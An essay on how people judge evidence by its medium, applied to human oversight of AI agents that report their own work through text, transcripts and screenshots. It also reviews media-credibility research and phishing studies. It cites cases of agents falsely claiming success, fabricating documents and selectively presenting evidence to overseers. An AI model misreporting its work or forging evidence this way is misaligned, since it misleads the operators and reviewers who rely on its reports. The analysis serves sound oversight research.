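# How people trust evidence by its medium, and what changes for human oversight of AI when AI can fake it

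## Why people judge a message by its medium

People decide how much to believe a claim partly by its content and partly by its medium. Most would trust a video of an accident over a rumour of one, and a payment log over someone's word that the money was sent. People who oversee AI systems rely heavily on the same habit because they seldom watch the systems work. Instead, they read an account of the work afterwards or look at a picture of the result.

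Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle. The agent replies that it has issued the refund and attaches a screenshot of the payment page with the word "Refunded" next to the order. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Each request it sends to a tool, such as opening a page or paying out £30, is a tool call. The transcript is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' responses.

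At the end of the day, the shop's manager has a sentence and a picture, and will probably put more weight on the picture. That is partly reasonable, because the sentence alone is weak evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer service, where a program compares the final state of the database with what the task required. One airline agent announced a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database held no record of it. Agents handling retail requests succeeded in 3,134 of 4,029 runs, and in about 47% of the failures the closing message still claimed that the job was done. Whether a screenshot would have served the customer better depends on how easily a failed run can produce one.

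### A shortcut that depends on the price of a fake

A channel, or medium, is the form in which evidence reaches a person, such as text, voice, video, a screenshot or a log. A channel-based trust heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person decides how much to believe a claim from its channel, without checking the claim. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish slowly weighing a message's content from using quick rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". They expect people to rely on the quick rules when the judgement seems unimportant. Trust by channel is one of these rules, and its best-known form is the realism heuristic, "seeing is believing".

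Judging a message by its medium is a lazy shortcut, but for most of history it has been a reasonable one. In *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Edward Cheng explains why by looking at how courts judge whether evidence is authentic. He says people start from a rough sense of how common forgeries are in a given medium, which depends partly on how hard forging is. People don't study every banknote because counterfeits are rare, thanks to security features in the paper, criminal penalties and government efforts to catch counterfeiters. Courts are much more suspicious of spoken testimony because any witness can easily lie, so they cross-examine witnesses and look for corroboration.

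On this account, no medium is trustworthy in itself, and the ranking of media can change. Today a handwritten note seems better evidence of its author than a computer printout. Cheng suggests that the order was probably the reverse in an earlier era, because a booklet or letterhead required expensive printing equipment while a handwritten note required only a pen. Electronic publishing and cheap colour printing reversed the order.

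Judging a message by its medium goes wrong when fakes become easier to make and people keep trusting the medium as much as before. This has already happened with photographs of damaged goods. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people to tell real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones, with subjects such as spoiled food, cracked screens and dented cars. On images from the two strongest generators, participants were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Tan and colleagues also cite press reports of customers who allegedly obtained refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken goods. An AI agent might deceive its manager in the same way.

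Cheng is fairly relaxed about this, expecting that once people know anyone can fabricate a video, they will stop giving video the benefit of the doubt and base their trust on who presents it. That seems right in the long run. But Cheng also grants that jurors who are new to the technology may misjudge evidence until then, and this transition period matters a great deal for AI oversight. Overseers learn what is hard to fake from years of dealing with people and ordinary software, while AI agents and the tools for making convincing images change within months.

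### What each overseer sees

Three people with different jobs oversee agents, and each gets a different channel.

The operator is the person who uses the agent, like the shop manager. The operator usually has the agent's report, which is its own account, in words, of what it did. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, point out that users often see only this final report, so the agent has information about the run that they lack. In their leading example, a user asks for a particular document and the download tool is unavailable. The agent writes a document itself, saves it, and reports a successful download. Operators also encounter misreporting outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' accounts of agents going wrong, includes one from a user who later found that one of 15 files had never been updated, contrary to the agent's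 report. Misreported actions of this kind made up 10.3% of the users' accounts. People chose to post these complaints, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misreport in general.

An evaluator who tests a model has the transcript, which is a far richer record than the report and is useful for more than catching false claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reads transcripts alongside pass rates because a bug in a test can stop an agent from solving it, and the pass rate alone would then make the agent look weaker than it is. But a transcript is a record of the run, not the result the user wanted. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines the transcript and the outcome separately. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the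 database.

The reviewer approves a piece of an agent's work, most often a change to a company's software, before it takes effect. Reviewers increasingly work from pictures. When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a platform for programming with agents, it argued under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs" that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents instead produce task lists, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google said let a person check their logic "at a glance". Cursor's *Capabilities*, a documentation page for a rival coding tool, describes agents that attach screenshots, videos and log references to a proposed change so that a reviewer can validate it quickly without fetching the code. The reviewer may also be unable to see the transcript, because Cursor's built-in diagnostics let team members without administrator rights fetch transcripts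 only of their own runs.

This arrangement shifts human attention towards screenshots, which feel the most like direct observation, even though the agent under review supplies them. The companies deserve little blame for this, because a long run can produce more tool output than anyone will read, and a reviewer who looks at a screenshot is better off than one who looks at nothing.

### What a screenshot is worth

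How much should the manager's belief move on seeing the screenshot? The answer turns on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false:

likelihood ratio = (share of successes with a screenshot) ÷ (share of failures with a screenshot)

A person can update a belief by expressing it as odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the evidence.

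In an illustrative case, the agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 tasks (80%), and 784 of those successes (98%) come with a success screenshot. How reliably a screenshot indicates success then depends on how many of the 200 failures also come with one.

| Share of failures with a success screenshot | Such failures per 1,000 tasks | Likelihood ratio | Belief in success, screenshot present | Belief in success, screenshot missing |
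|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 49 | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 120 | 1.6 | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| 98% | 196 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

If only 4 failures include a screenshot, then 784 of the 788 tasks with screenshots succeeded, and the manager can be 99.5% sure that a task with one succeeded. A screenshot is then 49 times as likely after a success as after a failure, so the odds of success rise from 4:1 to 196:1. If 120 failures include one, the manager can be only 86.7% sure. If screenshots appear as often in failures as in successes, the manager should stay at the original 80%.

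The manager sees the same picture in every row, so its sharpness and plausible layout do not show which row applies. A long run of successes that all came with screenshots does not show it either, because the rows differ in how the agent behaves when it fails. An operator who believes the screenshots will rarely find out that a task failed.

Researchers can measure such ratios when they know the true outcome, at least for agents' verbal claims. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models steered a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks, and a hidden program judged the physical result without telling the agent. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and in 3 of its 20 failures, so it was about 6.5 times as likely to claim success after succeeding as after failing. For Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own software, the counts were 36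 of 37 and 13 of 38, a ratio of about 2.8. A claim of success therefore raised the probability that an attempt had succeeded from 73% to 95% for Astra, and from 49% to 73% for Opus 5. The ratios are rough because there were few failures, and the two models ran in different software, so the results compare whole systems rather than the models alone. Some of the false claims may also be honest misjudgements, but that would not change the ratios.

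Claims of completion look like weaker evidence in customer service. Advani's retail agents succeeded 78% of the time, close to the hypothetical 80%, and claimed completion in 47% of their failures. Even if they had claimed it in every success, a claim would be only about 2.1 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

There are also real examples of the bottom row of the table. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports on agents working on websites that the experimenters had deliberately made harder. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of those runs, but 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Because these agents declared nearly every run complete, their declarations can't help anyone tell successful runs from failed ones.

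The manager could run the screenshot through a detector of fakes, but such detectors often make mistakes. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 images full of text, half of them AI-generated and most of them screenshots. None reached 80% accuracy. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 accepted 97.4% of the real images as real, but also 62.2% of the fakes. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 on whether an image is genuine, as weak as the evidence in the middle row of the table.

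### Who made it, who can change it, who chose to show it

"Is this screenshot real?" combines three separate questions: who made the record, who can change it, and who chose to show it.

People judging a record need to know who made it. An image of a payment page may be a capture from the agent's browser, or the agent may have drawn a lookalike. Agents do fabricate files when a task goes badly. When Guo and colleagues asked 11 models to download and analyse documents that did not exist, the models fabricated the source file in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 never did so, while one DeepSeek model did so in 70% of cases. A single record can also have several makers. In one of the browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, and the experimenters' rigged network sent back a false success message, which the transcript recorded accurately. The agent then declared the task finished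 without checking the order status.

According to Cheng, courts traditionally admitted a photograph only as an illustration of testimony, and a witness had to vouch that it was fair and accurate. With surveillance cameras, often no one had seen the event and could vouch for the image. Courts then began to accept evidence that the process that produced the image was reliable.

Communication researchers use the term warranting value for how far a piece of evidence lies beyond the control of the party it concerns. The payment company's own ledger, which the shop's agent can read but cannot edit, has more warranting value than an image file in the agent's folder. A bank statement comes from a reliable source, but the loan applicant can alter it before it reaches the lender. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used coding agents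 to put invented names and account numbers into 47 genuine financial documents, leaving the layout and amounts intact. Three experienced loan reviewers, who had not been told about the edits, made 132 judgements on the forged files. Only 14 of these (10.6%) pointed to something the editing had caused, in every case a mismatch between identifying numbers. Complaints about how a document looked never identified an edit. The study was small and exploratory, with only three reviewers and no unaltered files. It probably overstates how well reviewers would detect a careful forgery, because the researchers knowingly left in mismatches that a careful forger would have fixed.

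A true picture can mislead as well as a forged one, so it matters who chose to show it. Cheng mentions the pyramids of Giza, which appear to stand in empty desert when photographed from one side and against modern Cairo when photographed from the other. Cheng thinks such cases are memorable because they are unusual, since the White House looks much the same from anywhere. That may be true of tourists' photographs, but it is less reassuring when the party under review picks the angle. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts 56 claims in which a coding agent treated a finished step or a limited check as proof of some further result. One agent gave an assurance that a program would start without hanging, based on a genuine test result, but the test had never exercised the program's actual services.

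The same thing could happen with the kettle refund. The browser captures the payment page, and the agent attaches the unaltered image. A minute later, the customer's bank rejects the payment. The screenshot would pass any test of whether it is genuine, but the manager's calculation would still count the case as a failure with a success screenshot, just as it would if the screenshot were forged.

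## Whether video and voice are believed more than text: theory and experiments, 1986 to 2026

The shop manager who trusts the agent's screenshot over its sentence assumes that seeing is better evidence than reading. Since the 1980s, communication researchers have studied when and why people make that assumption. Experiments have found fairly consistently that people are somewhat more likely to believe an event happened if they watch it on video than if they read about it, but that video has a much smaller advantage over text in changing their opinions. There is less evidence on voice alone, and an experiment in India found almost no difference between sound recordings and text.

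### Easy to understand or hard to tamper with

The oldest of the theories concerns understanding rather than truth. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) asked why managers hold meetings about some problems and read reports about others. They defined the richness of information as its ability to "change understanding within a time interval", and ranked five media from richest to leanest: face-to-face talk, the telephone, personal documents such as letters, impersonal written documents, and numeric documents. Face-to-face talk ranks first because listeners can reply at once and check that they have understood, and because tone and body language add to the words. It is also more personal than a report, and ordinary language can express things that figures can't.

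Rich media help most when people disagree about what the question is. Managers deciding whether to buy another company, for example, have to talk until they share a view, because no data will settle it. Daft and Lengel considered lean media effective for well-understood matters, such as why clerical staff keep resigning, which a survey can answer. Whether a refund reached a bank account is also well understood, so a row of figures in a ledger is enough. A screen recording of the agent at work would be easier to follow, but that wouldn't make it better evidence that the money arrived.

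Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed the warranting principle in 2002 to explain how people who meet online judge the reliability of each other's self-descriptions. It predicts that observers give more weight to information with high warranting value, such as a friend's comment, than to what people write about themselves. A shy person and a sociable one can both write "I love parties" on a profile, so the line barely helps anyone tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Posts from a dozen friends about last night's party are better evidence, because the shy person would have more trouble getting them.

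Walther and colleagues tested the principle in 2009 with mock Facebook profiles that combined a user's own statements with comments from friends. When 125 participants judged how attractive the user was, the friends' comments overrode the user's own statements. In a companion experiment, 115 participants judged how outgoing the user was. The results were consistent with the principle, but also with rival explanations, such as a tendency to weigh negative remarks more heavily than positive ones.

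The principle describes what observers do, and they can be wrong about who controls the evidence. A manager who thinks an agent cannot write to a log file will trust the log even if the agent can write to it.

### From a feature of the technology to a judgement

People also respond to a medium without thinking about who controls it. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on how young people judge what they find online, describes how this might happen. MAIN stands for four groups of features: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

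The process begins with an affordance, something the technology lets people do, such as watch a video or send a reply. The affordance supplies a cue, which triggers a heuristic the user already knows, and the heuristic leads the user to judge quality and, from that, credibility. Sundar's example is an online shop that invites visitors to chat live with customer service. The invitation is a cue that makes visitors think of good service. They infer that a company with good service also provides good information, so they trust the site without having checked anything on it.

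A heuristic has this effect only under three conditions. The cue must be available in the person's mind at the moment of judgement. The rule must be accessible, which is more likely if the person uses it often, and it must be applicable to the case. The manager's screenshot meets all three, because the picture is on the screen, people rely on their eyes every day, and the question is whether something happened. If the agent sent a screenshot to show that the shop's refund policy was fair, the last condition would fail, because nobody can see fairness in a picture. People are often unaware that they are using a heuristic, and when asked why they believe a message, they tend to say it just feels credible.

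The realism heuristic applies to video. It is the rule that people trust content more the more it resembles the real world. Sundar argues that text leaves more room for error and deception because a writer has to describe a scene in words and a reader has to picture the scene from those words. Video seems to need neither step.

But Sundar also cites several studies in which college-age participants rated text, with or without pictures, above audio and video. The proposed explanation is another heuristic, in which people associate newspapers with stricter editing than broadcasters and so trust a website more if it looks like a newspaper. New formats can also impress people as cool or put them off as gimmicks.

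This flexibility weakens the model. If one heuristic favours video and another favours text, researchers can fit the model to almost any result afterwards, so it predicts little. Sundar acknowledged in 2008 that researchers had yet to specify which features trigger which cues. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the size of video's advantage.

### Belief as the default

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, gives the medium a smaller role. In Levine's summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and normally don't even think to doubt it. Levine saw this pattern as a graduate student, in an experiment where participants leaned towards belief even after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. Levine at first put this down to lazy or flawed thinking, but now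 considers the tendency to believe useful, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could hardly work without it.

If Levine is right, people already tend to believe text, so video adds less credibility than the realism heuristic suggests. Seeing the speaker also does little to help people detect lies. *I Told You So!* (2026) cites an analysis of 120 studies in which nearly 75% of 158 supposed signs of lying were unrelated to lying, and puts people's accuracy at telling lies from truths at about 54%, barely better than guessing.

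In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people in the United States short clips of speakers telling true or invented stories about someone they knew. Some clips were the original recordings, some had smoothed skin and an artificial background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. Participants judged between 58% and 62% of the clips truthful in every version, although half were lies, and they were no worse at telling true stories from invented ones in the altered clips than in the originals. This suggests that they weren't judging honesty by the speakers' faces.

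The avatars did make speakers seem less trustworthy, so people can evidently trust a speaker less and still believe the story. Trustworthiness ratings fell by about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale among people who saw only avatars, and by 0.08 among those who saw avatars mixed with ordinary video.

Experiments like this one have a built-in problem because asking participants whether someone is lying suggests that the person might be. Levine's commentary *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies in real time. An operator reading an agent's report at the end of the day gets no such prompt.

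The commentary recommends trust where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is widespread or damaging. The case for trusting by default therefore depends on how honest people are, so it doesn't automatically extend to AI agents, which in Advani's study often claimed success after failing.

### Watching compared with reading

Doctored videos on WhatsApp have contributed to mob killings in India. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) asked whether the same falsehoods would be as powerful in text or audio. Field staff approached 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna and showed each person one false story as a WhatsApp message, in text, audio or video. One story was about rice made of plastic and another about a terrorist who posed as a clothes seller. In the third, a politician asking for votes seemed drunk because someone had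 slowed down the soundtrack.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the credibility of the video versions at 4.58 on average, the audio versions at 3.94 and the text versions at 3.87. They found video clearly more credible than the other two, but audio no more credible than text. The gap between video and text is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average). One participant thought the rice story was real because "I saw the plastic rice being made in front of me".

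Video's advantage appeared among people who cared little about the issue, while those who cared a lot believed text and audio more. That fits the idea that people fall back on rules of thumb when a judgement seems unimportant, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants rated the issue's importance after they had seen the story, and their ratings correlated strongly with how far they believed it (0.75). Some may have rated plastic rice as an important issue because they had just come to believe in it. The researchers also picked stories that already existed as videos and made the other versions from them, which may have favoured video.

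A far larger pair of experiments found a smaller advantage. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, the 7,609 American participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the images, or receive nothing.

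The researchers asked separately whether participants believed a person had said something and whether they agreed with it. For example, one clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. Participants who had watched the clip or read its transcript said how sure they were that Sanders had really said this. All participants, including those who had seen neither, said whether they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

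| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average viewer would be surer that the event happened than about 60% of readers, but would agree with the message more strongly than only 53% or 54% of them. Across all 72 messages, video's largest effect on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief that the event happened.

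In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, used advertisements for stain remover to illustrate the difference between believing that something happened and being persuaded by it. A viewer can believe that the stain came out and still not want to buy the product. Conversely, someone can doubt that a politician made a claim but still be persuaded by the claim because it fits what they already think.

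Wittenberg and colleagues concluded that worries about the unparalleled persuasiveness of fake video may be somewhat premature. That is fair for political opinion, but it should not much reassure people who oversee AI agents. The manager is not forming an opinion but checking whether an event happened, in this case a refund, so the larger figures in the table are the relevant ones.

All the clips in those experiments were genuine as far as the researchers knew, so the results don't show how much video adds to belief in a fabrication. Participants also had to look at whatever they received, whereas people outside a laboratory choose what to look at. Wittenberg later investigated whether video's strength lies in capturing and holding attention, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. If so, the experiments understate video's influence in a code review, where a reviewer may play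 the recording and never open the log.

### When the picture looks wrong

Video can also lose credibility by looking odd. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) altered the picture or sound of one educational talk about viruses in three experiments, with their hypotheses and analysis plans registered in advance. Viewers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the talk was on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiments had no text version, so they can't show whether people believe video more than writing.

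In the first experiment, with 333 people, a ghostly double image lowered the average rating from 6.2 to 5.8. The second, with 355 people, tested a fainter double image, an echo on the voice and a soundtrack that ran one second late. None of these versions scored significantly lower than the untouched video, although the double image and the late soundtrack scored lower than the echo. In the third, with 365 people, the presenter had a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Only the combination clearly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64, or about half a standard deviation.

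Suspicion seems to explain the loss of credibility better than the researchers' own hypothesis, which was that poor quality makes a video harder to take in. That hypothesis doesn't explain the third experiment, where viewers found the synthetic versions as easy to follow as the original. In all three experiments, people who thought the video had been altered gave it lower ratings, and the correlation was strongest in the third (−0.40). In that experiment, 14% of those who watched the unaltered video also thought it had been altered. A correlation can't show whether suspicion caused the disbelief or the reverse, but the pattern roughly fits Levine's theory.

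The result is only partly reassuring, because the fully synthetic presenter still scored 5.64 out of 7. The researchers also made their fakes in 2023, by pasting a small animated face into the original footage. Better generators leave fewer visible flaws, so the penalty has probably shrunk. The script was the same in every version, so viewers rated the same information lower because of how it looked. An overseer could likewise distrust a glitchy capture of a real refund and accept a clean picture of one that never happened.

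### Where source and prior belief matter more

In the Indian experiment, the subject of the story affected credibility much more than the medium did. Differences between the three stories accounted for about 21% of the variation in credibility and the medium for about 5%, in each case with the other factors set aside. Participants found the story about the drunken politician less credible than those about plastic rice or the disguised terrorist. When they explained why a story seemed real or fake, over 70% in every medium drew on prior experience. Some believed the plastic rice story because they had heard of adulterated oil and turmeric. Only 26% of those who saw a video mentioned its realism.

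Prior belief seems to affect how credible people find a claim overall more than it affects how much credibility video adds. In their American study, Wittenberg and colleagues found no consistent differences in video's advantage by party, age, political knowledge or inclination to think analytically. This is hard to reconcile with the Indian finding that video swayed mainly people who cared little about the issue. The American result deserves more weight because it comes from far more participants and 72 messages instead of three.

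The apparent source can change a judgement even when the medium stays the same. Sundar describes an earlier experiment in which participants read identical online news stories but were told different things about who had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had, and highest when they thought other users had. Sundar attributes the computer's advantage over the editors to a "machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine is objective and has no ideological bias. An operator who applies that assumption to an AI agent will treat its report as neutral, like an instrument reading, although the agent is describing its own work.

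The manager is in a weaker position than most of these participants. People in Delhi had views about food adulteration and politicians before the message arrived, and Facebook users can compare a profile with what friends write. A manager rarely has a prior opinion about whether a particular kettle refund went through, and the agent is the only source. The picture therefore probably influences the manager more than it influenced participants in the experiments.

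## Browser padlocks, warnings and approval screens, 2005 to 2025

A bank's web page was among the first kinds of evidence that anyone could copy perfectly at almost no cost. A browser has to download a page's text and pictures to display them, so a thief can save them and put them up at another address. In phishing, an email lures people to such a copy, which collects their passwords or card numbers. An industry group received reports of more than 26,000 phishing sites in August 2006 (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007, *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*). Browser makers and banks responded by adding signs of authenticity that a page's author could not, in theory, produce. Researchers then tested whether people used these signs and found that people mostly did not.

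### What the padlock certified

The best-known sign was the small padlock in the frame of the browser window. It meant the connection used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. Before showing the padlock, the browser checked the site's certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address. To get an ordinary certificate, an applicant only had to show control of the address, for instance by receiving email there.

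The padlock therefore meant that nobody between the user and the named address could read or alter what passed between them. It had high warranting value for that narrow claim, because the browser drew it and the site could not. But it did not show who owned the address. Someone could register bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w, and obtain a valid certificate for it. The browser would then encrypt victims' connections to the thief's site and display the padlock.

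Users had varied ideas of what the padlock meant. For *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) interviewed 22 university students and staff. Ten said, roughly correctly, that the padlock protected data they sent. Four had no idea what it meant, and one thought it stopped the site from reading passwords. Fifteen said they never paid attention to it.

Other people took the padlock as a sign of an honest site. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues showed people in Britain a picture of a bank's login page and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in. Depending on the version of the page, between 21% and 35% of those who gave reasons said the padlock or another sign of HTTPS made them feel comfortable. One wrote that the padlock made the site seem "secure enough to use safely".

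### Judging a site by its looks

Before the interviews, Dhamija and colleagues had asked the same 22 people to pick out the fakes among 19 websites. Seven were real, nine were copies of actual phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers had built using advanced tricks. Participants could click around freely and knew that any site might be fake. On average, they judged 11.6 sites correctly, when guessing would have given 9.5.

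The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page, at an address that spelled "West" with two v's instead of a w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, and 17 cited the page's content as a reason for their verdict. Two mentioned an animated bear, which seemed convincing "because that would take a lot of effort to copy". They were judging the page by how hard it would be to forge, as courts do in Cheng's account, but they misjudged the difficulty, because saving a video file takes no more effort than saving a paragraph.

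Six people clicked on a security company's logo, which opened a genuine page confirming the real bank's certificate. Any site could link to that page, so the link was no evidence that the site it came from was genuine. One of the people fooled was a customer of the bank and had expert knowledge of security.

The five participants who looked only at the content of pages, and never at the browser's frame, had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9 out of 19. Trusting good design also led people to reject real sites. The broker E*Trade's real login page for mobile phones had no graphics, and 17 of the 22 participants called it a fake.

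One man judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. He opened a second browser window, typed in each company's address by hand, and compared the two sites. He had done this routinely since a relative fell for a fake PayPal site. It worked because he reached the company by a route that the sender of a phishing email doesn't control.

### Signs that people don't miss

A browser padlock protects people only if they notice when it is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007) with 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, who did small online banking tasks such as looking up a balance. Some used their own accounts. Others played a doctor with a test account, and some of these also read that the doctor worried about password security.

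The researchers made the connection look less safe at each of three logins. First they removed the padlock and the other signs of HTTPS. Next they removed a picture that each customer had chosen when signing up, which the bank displayed above the password box to show that the site was genuine. In its place they put a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature, with "maintenance" misspelt. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. The table shows how many people typed the password anyway.

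| Change to the login | Played a role | Played a role, told about security | Used own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and HTTPS removed | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture removed | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

Nobody stopped logging in when the padlock was missing, and two people stopped when the picture was missing, although the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. A fake site can't easily know which picture a customer chose, so its absence should be strong evidence of a fake. But customers had to treat the missing picture as evidence, and a short excuse on the page was enough to explain it away.

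The picture also gave some false comfort, because attackers who relayed messages between a customer and the real bank could fetch and display the right one. One participant ignored the browser's warning, then typed in the password when the correct picture appeared.

The changes always came in the same order, so the table can't show which sign works best. By the time the warning appeared, people had already seen two other changes and may have become suspicious. Three people refused to take part because of privacy worries, and they might have been more careful than the rest. Even if all three had stopped at the missing picture, most people using their own accounts would still have carried on.

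Adding more signs to the browser did not stop fake sites from fooling people. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested security toolbars, browser add-ons meant to help people recognise fake sites. Participants played a personal assistant who handled an employer's email and protected his passwords. They had a tutorial on the toolbar, yet the fake sites fooled them 34% of the time. Many ignored the toolbar when a page looked convincing, even though the researchers had asked them to watch it.

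### Padlocks that anyone can draw

People who do look for a padlock may look in the wrong place. A padlock in the browser's frame depends on a certificate, while one inside the page is only a picture the page's author added. In interviews, Dhamija and colleagues found that some people trusted the picture more. Banks had encouraged this confusion by putting pictures of padlocks on their own pages. Another phishing study, *Deceit and Deception*, found that third-party endorsement logos made sites with deceptive addresses seem more authentic.

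The same trick works with a whole browser window. Jackson and colleagues asked 27 people, most from the Seattle area, to judge 12 sites posing as PayPal or the Bank of the West. Some of the fakes displayed an imitation browser window inside the page, with the bank's correct address in its address bar. Clicking the imitation window's padlock brought up fake certificate details. The window also had a fake phishing filter, which reported that the site was not suspicious. Users could drag the window, but only within the page that contained it.

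Participants judged these fakes genuine 63% of the time. The figure was the same when the inner window was blue and the real one around it was silver. Only three people rejected all the fakes, and none of them relied on how the windows looked. Two had tried a feature that the researchers hadn't built, such as the right-click menu, and grew suspicious when nothing happened. The third refused to trust any pop-up window.

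The researchers also tested a stronger certificate, called extended validation, which a certificate authority issues only after checking that a legally registered business runs the site. Internet Explorer 7 turned its address bar green for such sites, but this didn't help participants spot fakes. Participants who had read the browser's help file beforehand were more likely to accept both real and fake sites. Several of them had concluded that the browser would warn them about every fake, so they took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety, which it is only if the browser rarely misses a fake. The groups had only about nine people each, so the size of the help file's effect is uncertain.

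In the earlier experiment, one fake page contained a screenshot of PayPal's real, encrypted page, and it fooled 11 of 22 people. The shop manager's screenshot of a refund has the same weakness, because no browser has checked any address or padlock that appears in it.

### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that wear out

A browser can interrupt people who overlook quiet signs. For *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told 60 people in Pittsburgh that they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that seemed to come from the shop and asked them to follow a link about the order. The link led to a fake login page.

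| Warning on the fake page | Participants | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: blocks the page until the user chooses | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: blocks the page until the user chooses | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: small box beside the page | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The small warning box did not work. It could take five seconds to appear, and if people were already typing, their keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people in that group failed to notice it at least once. The warnings that blocked the page worked far better, and they could help even people who misunderstood them. Two participants closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link in the email again, repeating this four or five times. They then decided that the website was broken and gave up, which kept their passwords safe.

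Both blocking warnings interrupted people, but Internet Explorer's did worse than Firefox's, probably because of habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked much like its warning for expired certificates, which people often met on harmless sites. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen their warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Across the experiment, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). One said they always ignored those warnings.

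The comparison isn't perfect, because participants used the browser they already had at home rather than one assigned at random. But it fits earlier work by Amer and Maris, which Egelman and colleagues cite. Microsoft Windows users began to dismiss messages unread after seeing them several times, and then did the same with similar messages in new situations. Only a message that seemed more urgent regained their attention.

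People stop reading warnings when nearly all of them are false alarms, and this habituation is easy to mistake for laziness. Suppose an employee's browser shows a certificate warning 200 times a year because certificates on the company's own pages have expired, and once because of an attack. Any given warning then has about a 0.5% chance of signalling an attack. Dismissing every warning unread saves time 200 times and does serious harm once. Reducing false alarms would raise the chance that a warning is real, but clearer wording would not. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who must approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

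Some people don't read even an unfamiliar warning. When Dhamija and colleagues ended their experiment with a warning about an unverified certificate, 15 of the 22 participants immediately clicked "OK". Only one could explain afterwards what he had agreed to or refused.

### What role-play distorts

All these experiments were artificial, which biased their results in different directions. In two of them, the researchers asked participants to look for fakes, which people seldom do when paying a bill, so those results probably understate how often fakes succeed in ordinary use.

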